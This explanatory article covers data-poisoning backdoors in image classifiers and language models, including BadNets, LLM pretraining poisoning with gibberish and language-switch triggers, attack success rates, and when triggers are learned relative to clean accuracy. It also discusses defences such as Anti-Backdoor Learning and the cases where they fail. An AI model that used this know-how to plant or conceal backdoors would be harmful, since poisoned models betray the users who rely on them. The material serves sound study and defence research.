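# When a backdoor becomes active during training, and why clean accuracy does not show it

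## What a backdoor is and how its progress in training is measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means secretly adding altered examples to the model's training data.

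In many image models, the trigger begins to work before the network has become good at its ordinary task, but in other settings this happens long after accuracy on ordinary inputs has levelled off. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the backdoor and the ordinary task separately throughout training. They also have to define beforehand when the trigger counts as working and when accuracy counts as levelled off.

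The standard image example of a backdoor is a stop sign that a detector mistakes for a speed-limit sign. It comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu et al. trained a detector to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To poison part of the training set, they superimposed a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on photographs of stop signs and labelled the altered images as speed-limit signs. The trained detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with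 95% confidence.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on a corpus that contained a few poisoned documents. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then gibberish. The resulting models continued ordinary prompts normally but produced gibberish when a prompt ended with the trigger phrase. The researchers chose gibberish, which has little value to an attacker, partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be observed only after further fine-tuning. This makes the experiment useful for studying when a backdoor becomes active.

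### Poisoned samples and how to count them

A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker has altered, usually by adding the trigger. The poison count is the number of distinct poisoned samples. The poisoning rate is their share of the training set, which Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write as

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{poisoned samples}}{\text{poisoned samples} + \text{clean samples}}$$

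The same count of poisoned documents can correspond to very different poisoning rates. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) for a model with 600 million parameters, but 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, because the larger model was trained on far more clean text.

Rates from different papers also need to be compared with care because their denominators differ. Those two percentages are shares of tokens, while rates in image work are normally shares of samples. In *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) give the rate as a share of a single class. In one experiment they altered 30% of the handwritten threes in a digit dataset with about 6,000 training images for each of ten digits, which is roughly 1,800 images, or 3% of the whole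 set. The rate also depends slightly on how the poison is added. An attacker who adds 5,000 triggered copies to 50,000 clean images gets a rate of 9.1% by the formula above, while one who alters 5,000 of the 50,000 in place gets 10%.

The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned samples carry a false label. Here, pictures of stop signs are labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep their true label. The attacker would put the yellow square on real speed-limit signs, hoping that the network learns to associate the square with speed-limit signs and later classifies a stop sign with the square as a speed-limit sign. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker, one who can submit examples to a dataset while someone else labels them.

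### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

At each training step, the program takes a small batch of examples, computes how wrong the network is on them, and adjusts the weights slightly. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so with 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch lasts 500 steps. Image classifiers commonly train for many epochs; Barni and colleagues used 20 for digits and 100 for traffic signs. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned language models for only one epoch. Progress in such a run has to be measured in steps, because a plot by epoch would have a single point. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, which a researcher can test later.

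Attackers often can't control how long a model trains. Guo and colleagues distinguish an attacker who runs the whole training process, as in *BadNets*, from one who can only tamper with the data. The second attacker can't choose when training stops, so a backdoor that needs 60 epochs to form is useless in a model that trains for 20.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Let $f$ be the network at some checkpoint, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ a set of test inputs that played no part in training, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ their true labels. Clean accuracy is the share that the network gets right:

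$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}}{n}$$

This is what ordinary validation measures. Now let $T(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $t$ the attacker's target label. The attack success rate, or ASR, is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq t \ \text{and}\ f(T(x_i)) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq t\}}$$

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) expresses the same quantity as the probability that the model assigns the target label to a triggered input when its true label is different.

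The condition $y_i \neq t$ excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. If a network with no backdoor is right 93% of the time on ten equally common classes, it will still recognise most images of the target class after a meaningless sticker is added to every test image. Counting those as successes would add 9.3 percentage points to its ASR. Without them, the only "successes" are ordinary mistakes that happen to land on the target, under 1% if the mistakes spread evenly. In object detection, where a model must find and name several things in a picture, *DETOUR* (2026) likewise does not count objects that already belong to the target class as successfully attacked. ASR can still mislead at the very start of training, when a network that has learned next to nothing may give the same answer to every input. If that answer happens to be the target, its ASR is 100%, but its clean accuracy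 is only at chance level, which distinguishes this case from a working backdoor.

Papers define attack success rate (ASR) differently. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) considers a traffic-sign attack that aims only to cause a wrong answer of any kind, and defines success as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones. Barni and colleagues averaged their traffic-sign results over the seven of sixteen classes where the attack worked best, which raises the average. They also varied the strength of the trigger at test time. One network, with the digit four as its target, had an ASR of 67% when the trigger was as faint as in training and 90% when it was stronger. An ASR curve therefore depends on the test trigger as well as the network.

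*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also reports the share of triggered inputs that still receive their original class. That share and the ASR add up to at most one. Any remainder is the share of inputs that the trigger, or plain error, has pushed into another class.

Clean accuracy and ASR need different definitions for language models. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. They defined clean accuracy as the share of outputs without the trigger in which the model did not switch, and ASR as the share with the trigger in which it did. They also measured near-trigger accuracy on prompts containing a similar-looking but different phrase, to check that the model had learned the exact trigger. For the gibberish attack, they measured perplexity, which rises as text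 becomes less predictable, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50 over output without it.

### Four curves, and what memorisation does to them

A researcher who knows which samples are poisoned can plot four curves over training:

- clean accuracy on test inputs
- training loss on clean samples
- training loss on poisoned samples
- ASR on unseen triggered inputs

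The loss is the penalty that training reduces. For a classifier, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label in the dataset, so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of 10% and a loss of 0.05 to about 95%. Wu and colleagues plotted the two losses separately for several attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They also recorded how often the network forgot a sample, meaning that its prediction matched the sample's label in one epoch but not in the next.

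The trainer under attack sees only clean accuracy and a single training loss averaged over the clean and poisoned samples. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a loss of 2.3 on the poisoned samples and 0.30 on the clean ones gives an average of 0.32, which is too close to 0.30 for the trainer to notice.

The loss on poisoned samples is a poor measure of the backdoor because it is computed on the training samples, whereas the attacker needs the trigger to work on new inputs. NIST cites research in which large networks memorised randomly selected datasets, and Turner and colleagues remark that expressive models can memorise planted outliers without performing worse on clean data. Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square, a dented rim and a hedge behind it, labelled "speed limit". The network can bring its loss on this picture close to zero by using the dent and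 the hedge. It would then still classify a different stop sign with the same yellow square as "stop". The trigger is the only feature that all the poisoned samples share, so using it is the simplest solution, but a network with spare capacity can also fit a handful of exceptions one by one. Barni and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, with false labels, a network can separate the poisoned samples only by the trigger.

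In clean-label attacks, low loss on the poisoned images is even weaker evidence that the network has learned the backdoor, because it doesn't need to memorise them. It can label a speed-limit sign with a yellow square correctly from the sign's natural features and ignore the square. Turner and colleagues tested this by restricting the standard attack to correctly labelled images. Even at 25% poisoning, the ASR rose above 50% for only one target class. To strengthen the attack, they made the poisoned images harder to recognise without the trigger.

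### Onset and lag

Onset is the first epoch or step at which ASR passes a stated level, such as 90%. Lag is onset minus the time at which clean accuracy comes within a stated distance of its final value. It is positive if the backdoor becomes active after clean accuracy has settled and negative if it becomes active before. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

| Epoch | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss on clean samples | Loss on poisoned samples | ASR (%) |
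|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 1.30 | 2.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 72 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 2 |
| 3 | 83 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 4 | 88 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 9 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 20 |
| 6 | 91 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 52 |
| 7 | 92 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 78 |
| 8 | 92 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 91 |
| 9 | 92 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 96 |
| 10 | 92 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 99 |

Clean accuracy ends at 92% and first comes within two points of that at epoch 5. ASR first passes 90% at epoch 8, a lag of three epochs. At epoch 5, the loss on poisoned samples has already fallen to 0.16, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 85% for the attacker's label, but the trigger works on only one in five unseen inputs.

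Other thresholds give other lags from the same ten rows:

| Onset when ASR reaches | Clean accuracy within 5 points (epoch 4) | Within 2 points (epoch 5) | Within 0.5 points (epoch 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (epoch 6) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 90% (epoch 8) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 99% (epoch 10) | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The lag ranges from six epochs to minus one depending on its definition, so changing the definition can reverse its sign and the claim about which came first. A lag is close to meaningless without its two thresholds, and lags from two papers are comparable only if the thresholds match.

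The onset can be located only to within the gap between checkpoints. If checkpoints are ten epochs apart and ASR is 5% at epoch 20 and 95% at epoch 30, the onset is somewhere between those two epochs. The lag can be computed only after training ends, because it depends on the final clean accuracy. If ASR never reaches the chosen level, the run has no onset, so the invented run would have looked like a failed attack if it had stopped at epoch 5.

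Onset and lag concern the time a network takes to learn the trigger during training. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different delay, which the attacker sets. A counter added to the trained model keeps the backdoor inactive after deployment until the trigger has appeared a set number of times.

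## Cases in which the trigger is learned before the task

When researchers train an image classifier from scratch on poisoned data, the network usually learns the trigger before the task. It fits the poisoned samples within a few epochs, while it still gets many clean ones wrong. The best-known evidence comes from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021). For each of nine attacks, they poisoned 10% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a small network on the resulting dataset. They then plotted the average loss separately for poisoned and clean samples.

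Four of the attacks use false labels. BadNets adds a small patch, Trojan adds a pattern designed to activate particular neurons, Blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and Dynamic uses a different pattern for each image. Two are clean-label attacks: SIG, the wave-like overlay of Barni and colleagues, and the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues. The other three (Feature Collision, DFST and Latent Backdoor) target the network's internal representation of an image.

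For all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned samples fell much faster than the loss on clean samples in the first few epochs. For six of them it was almost zero after two epochs, while SIG, Feature Collision and Latent Backdoor took longer. Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn stronger attacks faster, and the three slower attacks did have the lowest final attack success rates. But SIG and Latent Backdoor still reached 99.5% and 99.1%, within a percentage point of the faster attacks, so the pattern depends heavily on Feature Collision, at 88.5%. The evidence on poisoning rate is clearer. With BadNets at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster at each higher rate.

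In *DLP*, Ying and Wu (2023) trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and SIG, also at a 10% poisoning rate, and plotted training accuracy instead of loss. Early in training, accuracy was again higher on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones.

Both papers measured how well the network fitted its training samples, so neither gives an onset. For the false-label attacks, though, only learning the trigger plausibly explains such a quick fall in loss. Otherwise the network would have had to memorise about 5,000 wrongly labelled pictures in two epochs, before it could fit the correctly labelled ones. Clean accuracy probably settled much later. Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate, which scales each weight adjustment, to a tenth at epochs 20 and 70. Such cuts usually raise clean accuracy further. On this reasoning the lag was negative, probably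 by well over ten epochs.

The clean-label curves are harder to interpret. Ten per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images, the size of one whole class. If every image of the target class carries the trigger, the "poisoned" curve is the curve for that class, and the model could learn an easily recognised class faster than the others even if the trigger had no effect.

### Why the trigger is easy to learn

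Li and colleagues argue that the backdoor task is far easier than the real one, because the network only has to connect one pattern with one class, whereas recognising cats means coping with many colours, poses and backgrounds. They think attackers can't avoid this weakness, because a trigger that is hard to learn would either fail or need many more poisoned samples.

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients. A sample's gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how the loss on that sample would change if the weight changed. Training moves each weight against the average gradient of the batch, so samples whose gradients agree add up and samples whose gradients disagree partly cancel out. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) measures this agreement. For one weight, with $g$ its gradient on a single sample, it is

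$$\text{GSNR} = \frac{(\text{mean of } g)^2}{\text{variance of } g}$$

where the mean and variance run over a set of samples. Suppose four poisoned samples have gradients of 3, 4, 5 and 4 for some weight. The mean is 4, the variance is 0.5, and the GSNR is 32. Four clean samples from different classes might have gradients of 4, −3, 5 and −2. These are about as large, but their mean is only 1, their variance is 12.5, and the GSNR is 0.08.

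Wu and colleagues recorded the gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR), averaged over all weights, while training a network on CIFAR-10 with the Blend attack. It was much higher for poisoned samples than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength they tried, especially in the early epochs. They think this is because all the poisoned samples push the network towards one class, while the clean samples push it towards ten. The poisoned samples also produced larger gradients. They attribute this to the poisoned images coming from many classes and looking different from one another, so that giving them all the same label requires large changes to the network.

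The false labels themselves give the poisoned samples a smaller head start. If an attacker changes 10% of every class in CIFAR-10 to the target label, that label makes up 19% of all labels. A network that had learned only how common each label is would have a loss of about 1.7 on the poisoned samples and 2.3 on the clean ones.

Agreement among the poisoned samples does not help much if there are too few of them. With a poisoning rate of $\alpha$, the average gradient over the training set is

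$$g_{\text{all}} = (1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,g_{\text{poisoned}}$$

The clean average has nine times the weight of the poisoned one at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 999 times at 0.1%. Wu and colleagues found that at 0.1% the poisoned samples still had a high GSNR and large gradients, but their combined effect was too weak to dominate the updates. The network also forgot poisoned samples less often as the poisoning rate and trigger strength rose, but it forgot them less often than clean samples only when both were high enough.

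GSNR alone is therefore a poor measure of learning speed. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues report that poisoned samples had a lower GSNR when the poison was stronger. They suggest that the network learns such samples easily and then focuses on them less. In terms of gradients, this means that samples the network already fits produce only small updates.

### A defence that depends on the early lead

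Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) is also the name of the defence that Li and colleagues built on these curves. It assumes that the trainer controls the training process but does not know which samples are poisoned, or how many. In their CIFAR-10 experiments it had four steps:

1. For the first 20 epochs, train on all samples, but reverse the direction of learning for any sample whose loss is below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for its label. This stops clean samples from settling at a low loss. The loss on poisoned samples drops so fast that it gets below the threshold anyway.
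2. At epoch 20, the turning epoch, set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images.
3. Train for another 60 epochs on the full dataset to recover clean accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, at a very low learning rate, unlearn the 500 images by raising the loss on them while lowering it on the rest.

For a sample with loss $\ell$, the quantity that training reduces in the first step is $\operatorname{sign}(\ell - 0.5)\cdot\ell$. In the last step it is

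$$L = (\text{mean loss on the remaining samples}) - (\text{mean loss on the 500})$$

At a poisoning rate of 10%, about 4,500 poisoned samples remain in the training set during the last step. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning still works because all the poisoned samples share one target label, so breaking the link between the trigger and that label in a few samples can break it for the rest. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and average clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%.

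The reversal in the first step was essential. When Li and colleagues trained normally on data poisoned with BadNets and took the 1% of samples with the lowest loss at epoch 20, only 26% of these were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. With the reversal, all of them were poisoned. By epoch 20 of normal training, many clean samples also have a very low loss, so low loss distinguishes the poisoned samples for only a short time.

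Li and colleagues also moved the turning epoch. These are the ASRs that remained after the defence, in per cent, with clean accuracy averaged over the four attacks:

| Turning epoch | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 16.3 | 25.3 | 84.7 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 85.7 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 19.9 | 20.6 | 85.5 |
| 40 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 83.6 |

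Epoch 20 gave the best overall result, but the differences are small. The reversal artificially maintains the gap, so these results do not show that poisoned samples would naturally stay ahead for 40 epochs.

Later defences use the same early signal. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several that refine how ABL separates poisoned from clean data. One of them, Progressive Isolation, works in stages to wrongly set aside fewer clean samples. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) still treats poisoned samples as generally easier to learn, but notes that some clean samples end training with a similar loss. Its method deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model by selecting low-loss samples in several rounds, which raises the poisoning rate of the selected subset. It then uses that model to find the poisoned samples in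 the full dataset.

### When the poisoned loss falls more slowly

Wu and colleagues found that a network does not always learn the trigger first. They trained a larger network, PreAct-ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, Blend and SIG, and varied the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger. In most runs, the loss on poisoned samples fell much faster than the loss on clean samples, and a higher poisoning rate or a stronger trigger made it fall faster still. In some BadNets runs, the loss on poisoned samples fell more slowly than the loss on clean samples, but the final attack success rate was still high.

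Some researchers suspect that the BadNets patch is too small to survive data augmentation, the random changes that many trainers make to training images to add variety. A common form of augmentation adds a four-pixel border to a 32-by-32 image and then cuts out a random 32-by-32 window, which has 81 possible positions. A three-by-three-pixel trigger in a corner of the original image stays whole in 25 of them, loses some pixels in 24 and disappears in 32.

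When the square disappears, the network sees an ordinary picture with a wrong label. Even a network that always responds correctly to the trigger will have a high loss on this picture unless it has memorised it. The trigger is intact when ASR is measured, so the attack can still succeed. The slow loss curves in these runs are therefore compatible with either an early or a late backdoor, and only an ASR curve could distinguish them.

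Li and colleagues trained their backdoored models without augmentation because it weakens the attacks. Its absence may be one reason all nine attacks showed the early lead. They also mention a 2019 study by Yanyao Shen and Sujay Sanghavi, which found that networks were more accurate on clean samples early in training, but they point out that it covered only simple BadNets attacks. Wu and colleagues later found their exception with BadNets too, so the earlier result now looks less like an oddity.

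If clean samples have the lowest loss, ABL sets them aside, unlearns them and leaves the backdoor in place. This happens whether the model learns the backdoor late or the loss is just a poor guide to it. Wu and colleagues saw this with the label-consistent attack. At a 5% poisoning rate, all 500 samples that ABL set aside were clean. A random choice would have included about 25 poisoned ones, so the poisoned samples must have been harder to fit than average. That makes sense for this attack, which alters images to make them harder to recognise without the trigger. At a 10% rate, all 500 were poisoned. If that rate refers to the whole training set, every image in the target class carried the trigger.

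Li and colleagues got a better result against the same attack at a much lower poisoning rate of 1%, with ABL cutting the ASR from 54% to zero. The two experiments used different networks, and Li and colleagues used no augmentation before the turning epoch. Either difference could explain why the results conflict.

### How attacks differ across the phases of training

Most of this evidence concerns the first few epochs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, followed several attacks through 120 epochs on CIFAR-10. They measured the mutual information between the input $X$ and the output $T$ of the network's last hidden layer:

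$$I(X;T)=\sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\,\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

This value is high if much can be inferred about the input from the layer's output, and zero if nothing can. In an ordinary network, almost any two images produce slightly different outputs, so the value hardly changes during training. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the network's layers, which hides the smallest differences.

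They divide training into four phases: early learning, when $I(X;T)$ rises; a transition around its peak; compression, when the network discards details it does not need; and final convergence. They also drew two-dimensional maps of the layer's output to see how the network grouped the images. The table gives the main results for false-label attacks that poisoned 10% of the images and a label-consistent attack that poisoned 25% of the target class. WaNet, which the earlier experiments did not include, slightly warps the image.

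| Attack | Poisoned samples in early learning | Poisoned samples later |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Form their own cluster | Remain separate and split into smaller groups by original content |
| Blend | Form a compact cluster of their own | Remain in a small, detached cluster |
| WaNet | Mix with the clean samples | Separate into a loose cluster |
| Label-consistent | Scatter among the clean clusters | Merge into the target class |

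BadNets and Blend fit the pattern of early learning. WaNet fits it less well, although its poisoning rate was the same and Liu and colleagues used no augmentation. Its warping leaves most of the image content intact, and the network begins to separate the poisoned images only during compression. This suggests a later onset for WaNet, but the time of onset can't be determined from these maps because they show how the network groups its training images, not when the trigger first works on new ones.

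Liu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 1% of the dataset, and to 10% of the target class for the label-consistent attack. For BadNets and the label-consistent attack, the hidden layer then carried less information about the network's own predictions on poisoned samples, which they interpret as lower confidence. They conclude that the network has more trouble learning the trigger consistently from fewer poisoned examples.

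### Low poisoning rates, clean labels and pretrained models

*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes the assumption behind ABL as typically valid for large triggers and high poisoning rates, but unreliable for small triggers, low rates and attacks with cover samples. A cover sample carries the trigger but keeps its true label, so the trigger does not always predict the attacker's label. In the paper's comparison, the network learned the poisoned samples first when the backdoor was strong and the clean samples first when cover samples made it weak. The order can therefore reverse, but cover samples caused the reversal here, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of a low poisoning rate alone.

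The defence in that paper uses two checks because neither works in both cases. The first compares a sample's given label with a pseudolabel, which is the label the model assigns to it. This check fails when the model learns the backdoor early, because the pseudolabel then matches the attacker's false label. The second looks for samples whose internal representations differ clearly from the rest, and it works when the backdoor is strong.

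*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) covers poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. Its defence adds a branch to the network that is meant to absorb the backdoor before the main network learns it. The branch captured the backdoor more quickly as the poisoning rate rose. At 1%, BadNets and Blend were harder to distinguish from clean features that are also easy to learn, and clean accuracy after the defence was lower, but the branch still absorbed most of the backdoor. Li and colleagues' ABL reduced the ASR of BadNets from 99.5% to 3.0% at the same poisoning rate. At 1%, these backdoors still seem to be learned before the task, but with a smaller lead.

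A clean-label attack that poisons little data may fail to implant a backdoor, which leaves no activation to time. *Decoy Shortcuts* reports an ASR of 48% for SIG and 1.8% for the label-consistent attack when 10% of the target class is poisoned. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is also 10% of the target class, and got 62% for SIG and 54% for the label-consistent attack. None of these runs reached an ASR of 90% by the end of training. The large gap between the two label-consistent results suggests that the attack's success depends heavily on details of the set-up.

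Even in ordinary false-label attacks, a network that starts from a pretrained encoder may not learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) compares networks trained from scratch with networks that start from such an encoder, a model that has already learned to extract useful features from images. In the networks trained from scratch, the loss fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones for both BadNets and Blend. When the encoder was clean and only the new dataset was poisoned, the network learned BadNets samples about as fast as clean ones and Blend samples more slowly. A likely reason is that the encoder already extracts most of the features needed for the clean task but has not been trained on the trigger. ABL also failed here, setting aside clean samples instead of poisoned ones whether it selected 1% or 5% of the data.

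## What sets the time a network needs to learn the trigger

A network learns a trigger as it would any other feature of the training data. How soon gradient descent learns it depends mainly on how strongly the trigger correlates with the target output. Features of the ordinary task can correlate with that output more or less strongly than the trigger does, so the network can learn either first. The simplest network that shows this has two weights per feature, and a short calculation gives its learning times.

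### Why strongly correlated features come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks that multiply the input by one set of weights and the result by another, with no nonlinear step in between. Such a network can compute only what a single set of weights can, but it learns differently. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which analyses nonlinear networks using linear modules, still treats linear ones as a tractable model of how depth affects learning.

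Take one feature, with a first weight $a$ and a second weight $b$. The network's response to the feature is $u = ab$. Let $s$ be the correlation strength, meaning the average over the training set of the feature's value times the desired output. If the features do not overlap and each has an average square of 1, gradient descent on the squared error gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

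where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other. Both start near zero, so they grow slowly at first and then speed each other up. If they start equal they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

The response rises along an S-shaped curve from almost zero to $s$. While it is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of $2s/\tau$, so a feature twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. The network learns stronger features sooner because it has a second layer of weights. With a single layer, the equation would be $\tau\,du/dt = s-u$, and every feature would reach half its final strength at the same time, $0.69\tau$.

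Saxe and colleagues found that this curve reasonably approximated learning in simulated linear networks that started from small random weights. It also came close for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that this match probably depends on the task.

### An illustration with a trigger

The following example is an illustration, not a result from Saxe and colleagues, who did not study backdoors. Suppose the trigger has amplitude $m$ in a share $p$ of the training samples and is absent from the rest. Suppose also that it is independent of all other features and must raise the output by 1 wherever it appears.

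1. The average of the trigger's value times the desired output is $pm$. The average square of its value is $pm^2$, where the earlier equations had 1.
2. The equation for the first weight becomes $\tau\,da/dt = b\,(pm - pm^2\,ab)$, and the one for $b$ changes in the same way.
3. The trigger's effect on the output is $v = m\,ab$, so the bracket equals $pm(1-v)$.
4. With $a=b$, the effect obeys

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = 2pm\,v(1-v)$$

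5. Integrating from a starting value $v_0$ to one half gives the time to half strength:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2pm}\,\ln\frac{1-v_0}{v_0}$$

With $v_0 = 0.001$, the logarithm is 6.9, and the time is about $3.45\tau/(pm)$. A clean feature that starts from 0.1% of its final strength takes $3.45\tau/s$ by the same reasoning.

| Feature | Strength ($s$ or $pm$) | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
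| Clean, strong | 1 | 3.5τ |
| Clean, weaker | 0.2 | 17τ |
| Clean, weak | 0.05 | 69τ |
| Trigger, $m=10$, $p=10\%$ | 1 | 3.5τ |
| Trigger, $m=1$, $p=10\%$ | 0.1 | 35τ |
| Trigger, $m=1$, $p=5\%$ | 0.05 | 69τ |
| Trigger, $m=1$, $p=1\%$ | 0.01 | 345τ |

A network learns a conspicuous trigger in a tenth of the data at the same time as the strong clean feature and before the weaker ones. It can learn a faint trigger in the same share of the data before or after clean accuracy settles, depending on which clean features the task needs. If the task needs only strong clean features, clean accuracy settles at about 3.5τ and the network learns the trigger about 31τ later. If the task also needs the weak clean feature, accuracy keeps rising until about 69τ, and the network learns the same trigger about 34τ before then. The learning rate sets the length of τ but does not affect the order.

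For a given trigger amplitude, the network needs a fixed number of encounters with poisoned samples to learn the trigger, however much clean data lies between them. The number of training steps this takes is therefore inversely proportional to the poisoning rate. Adding clean data increases the number of steps but not the number of epochs, because each epoch still contains the same poisoned samples.

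Trigger amplitude also affects the learning time in ways the table does not show. With the same starting weights, a trigger of larger amplitude has a larger starting effect $v_0$. If a trigger of amplitude 1 starts at 0.001, one of amplitude 10 starts at 0.01 and needs only 2.3τ when it is in 10% of the data. The attacker can also show a stronger trigger at test time than in training. If the faint trigger is in 10% of the training data and is shown at four times its training amplitude, it has an effect of one half after 25τ instead of 35τ. Turner and colleagues found that, in trained networks, a fully visible trigger raised the ASR to nearly 100% wherever their faint trigger had an ASR above 20%.

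### Nonlinear networks

Real networks are nonlinear, and classifiers normally minimise cross-entropy (the logarithmic loss) instead of squared error, but the basic result still holds. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) analysed a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Under cross-entropy, the time to reach a given confidence on a class was inversely proportional to the class's frequency times the size of its inputs, the counterpart of $pm$. If one class makes up 90% of the data and the other 10%, the rare class takes about nine times as long to learn when the inputs are the same size, and about equally long when its inputs are nine times as large. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that all samples of a class are identical and that the two classes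 activate different units from the start.

They also extended the equation to deeper networks, where the growth rate depends on the size of the input raised to the power $2/N$ for $N$ layers of weights. An input ten times as large therefore speeds up growth tenfold with two layers but only about threefold with four. If this carries over to triggers, a conspicuous one loses part of its advantage in a deep network.

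The linear model is least accurate when the task depends on combinations of inputs. Suppose every input is $+1$ or $-1$ and the label is the product of ten of them, a function known as a parity. No single input is correlated with the label, so $s$ is zero and a linear network never learns the task. Nonlinear networks can learn parities, but the time they need grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the product.

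In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used such functions to study spurious correlations, in which a feature that does not determine the label usually agrees with it. In one of their tasks, the true label was a parity of ten inputs, and a parity of four other inputs agreed with it in 90% of samples. The simpler the spurious feature and the more often it agreed with the label, the longer their two-layer network took to learn the true feature. The delay stayed small until the agreement passed a threshold, then rose steeply. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the true feature perfectly.

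Image classes are somewhat like parities, because a single pixel gives little information about whether a picture shows a cat. Their features may therefore have a low effective strength early in training, so a network can learn a patch in 10% of the images first. This would fit the finding that networks trained from scratch learn image backdoors early, while networks that start from a pretrained encoder no longer learn them before the clean features. In the illustration, a clean feature of strength 1 that starts at 30% of its final strength reaches half in 0.4τ instead of 3.5τ.

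*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves a similar result. When a two-layer nonlinear image network has learned the spurious feature, its weights for the true feature have barely changed from their starting values. But spurious features in this research typically appear in most training samples, while an attacker may poison 1% or less. The results therefore support an early onset for strong, common triggers but provide little evidence about rare ones.

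A network does not always learn one feature clearly before the other. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, which a network learns in stages, with each simple part helping it to learn the next. In these experiments, the network learned the true and spurious features at the same time. The researchers point out that methods for removing spurious features fail in such cases if they rely on the network learning those features first. Backdoor defences based on early loss have the same weakness.

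### When the content of the image competes with the trigger

The illustration also ignores the rest of the poisoned image. In a dirty-label attack, that content is evidence against the attacker's label. A stop sign with a yellow square still looks like a stop sign, and the trigger has to outweigh the sign's own features before the network changes its answer. If the network learns those clean features first, it therefore needs a stronger response to the trigger for the backdoor to work.

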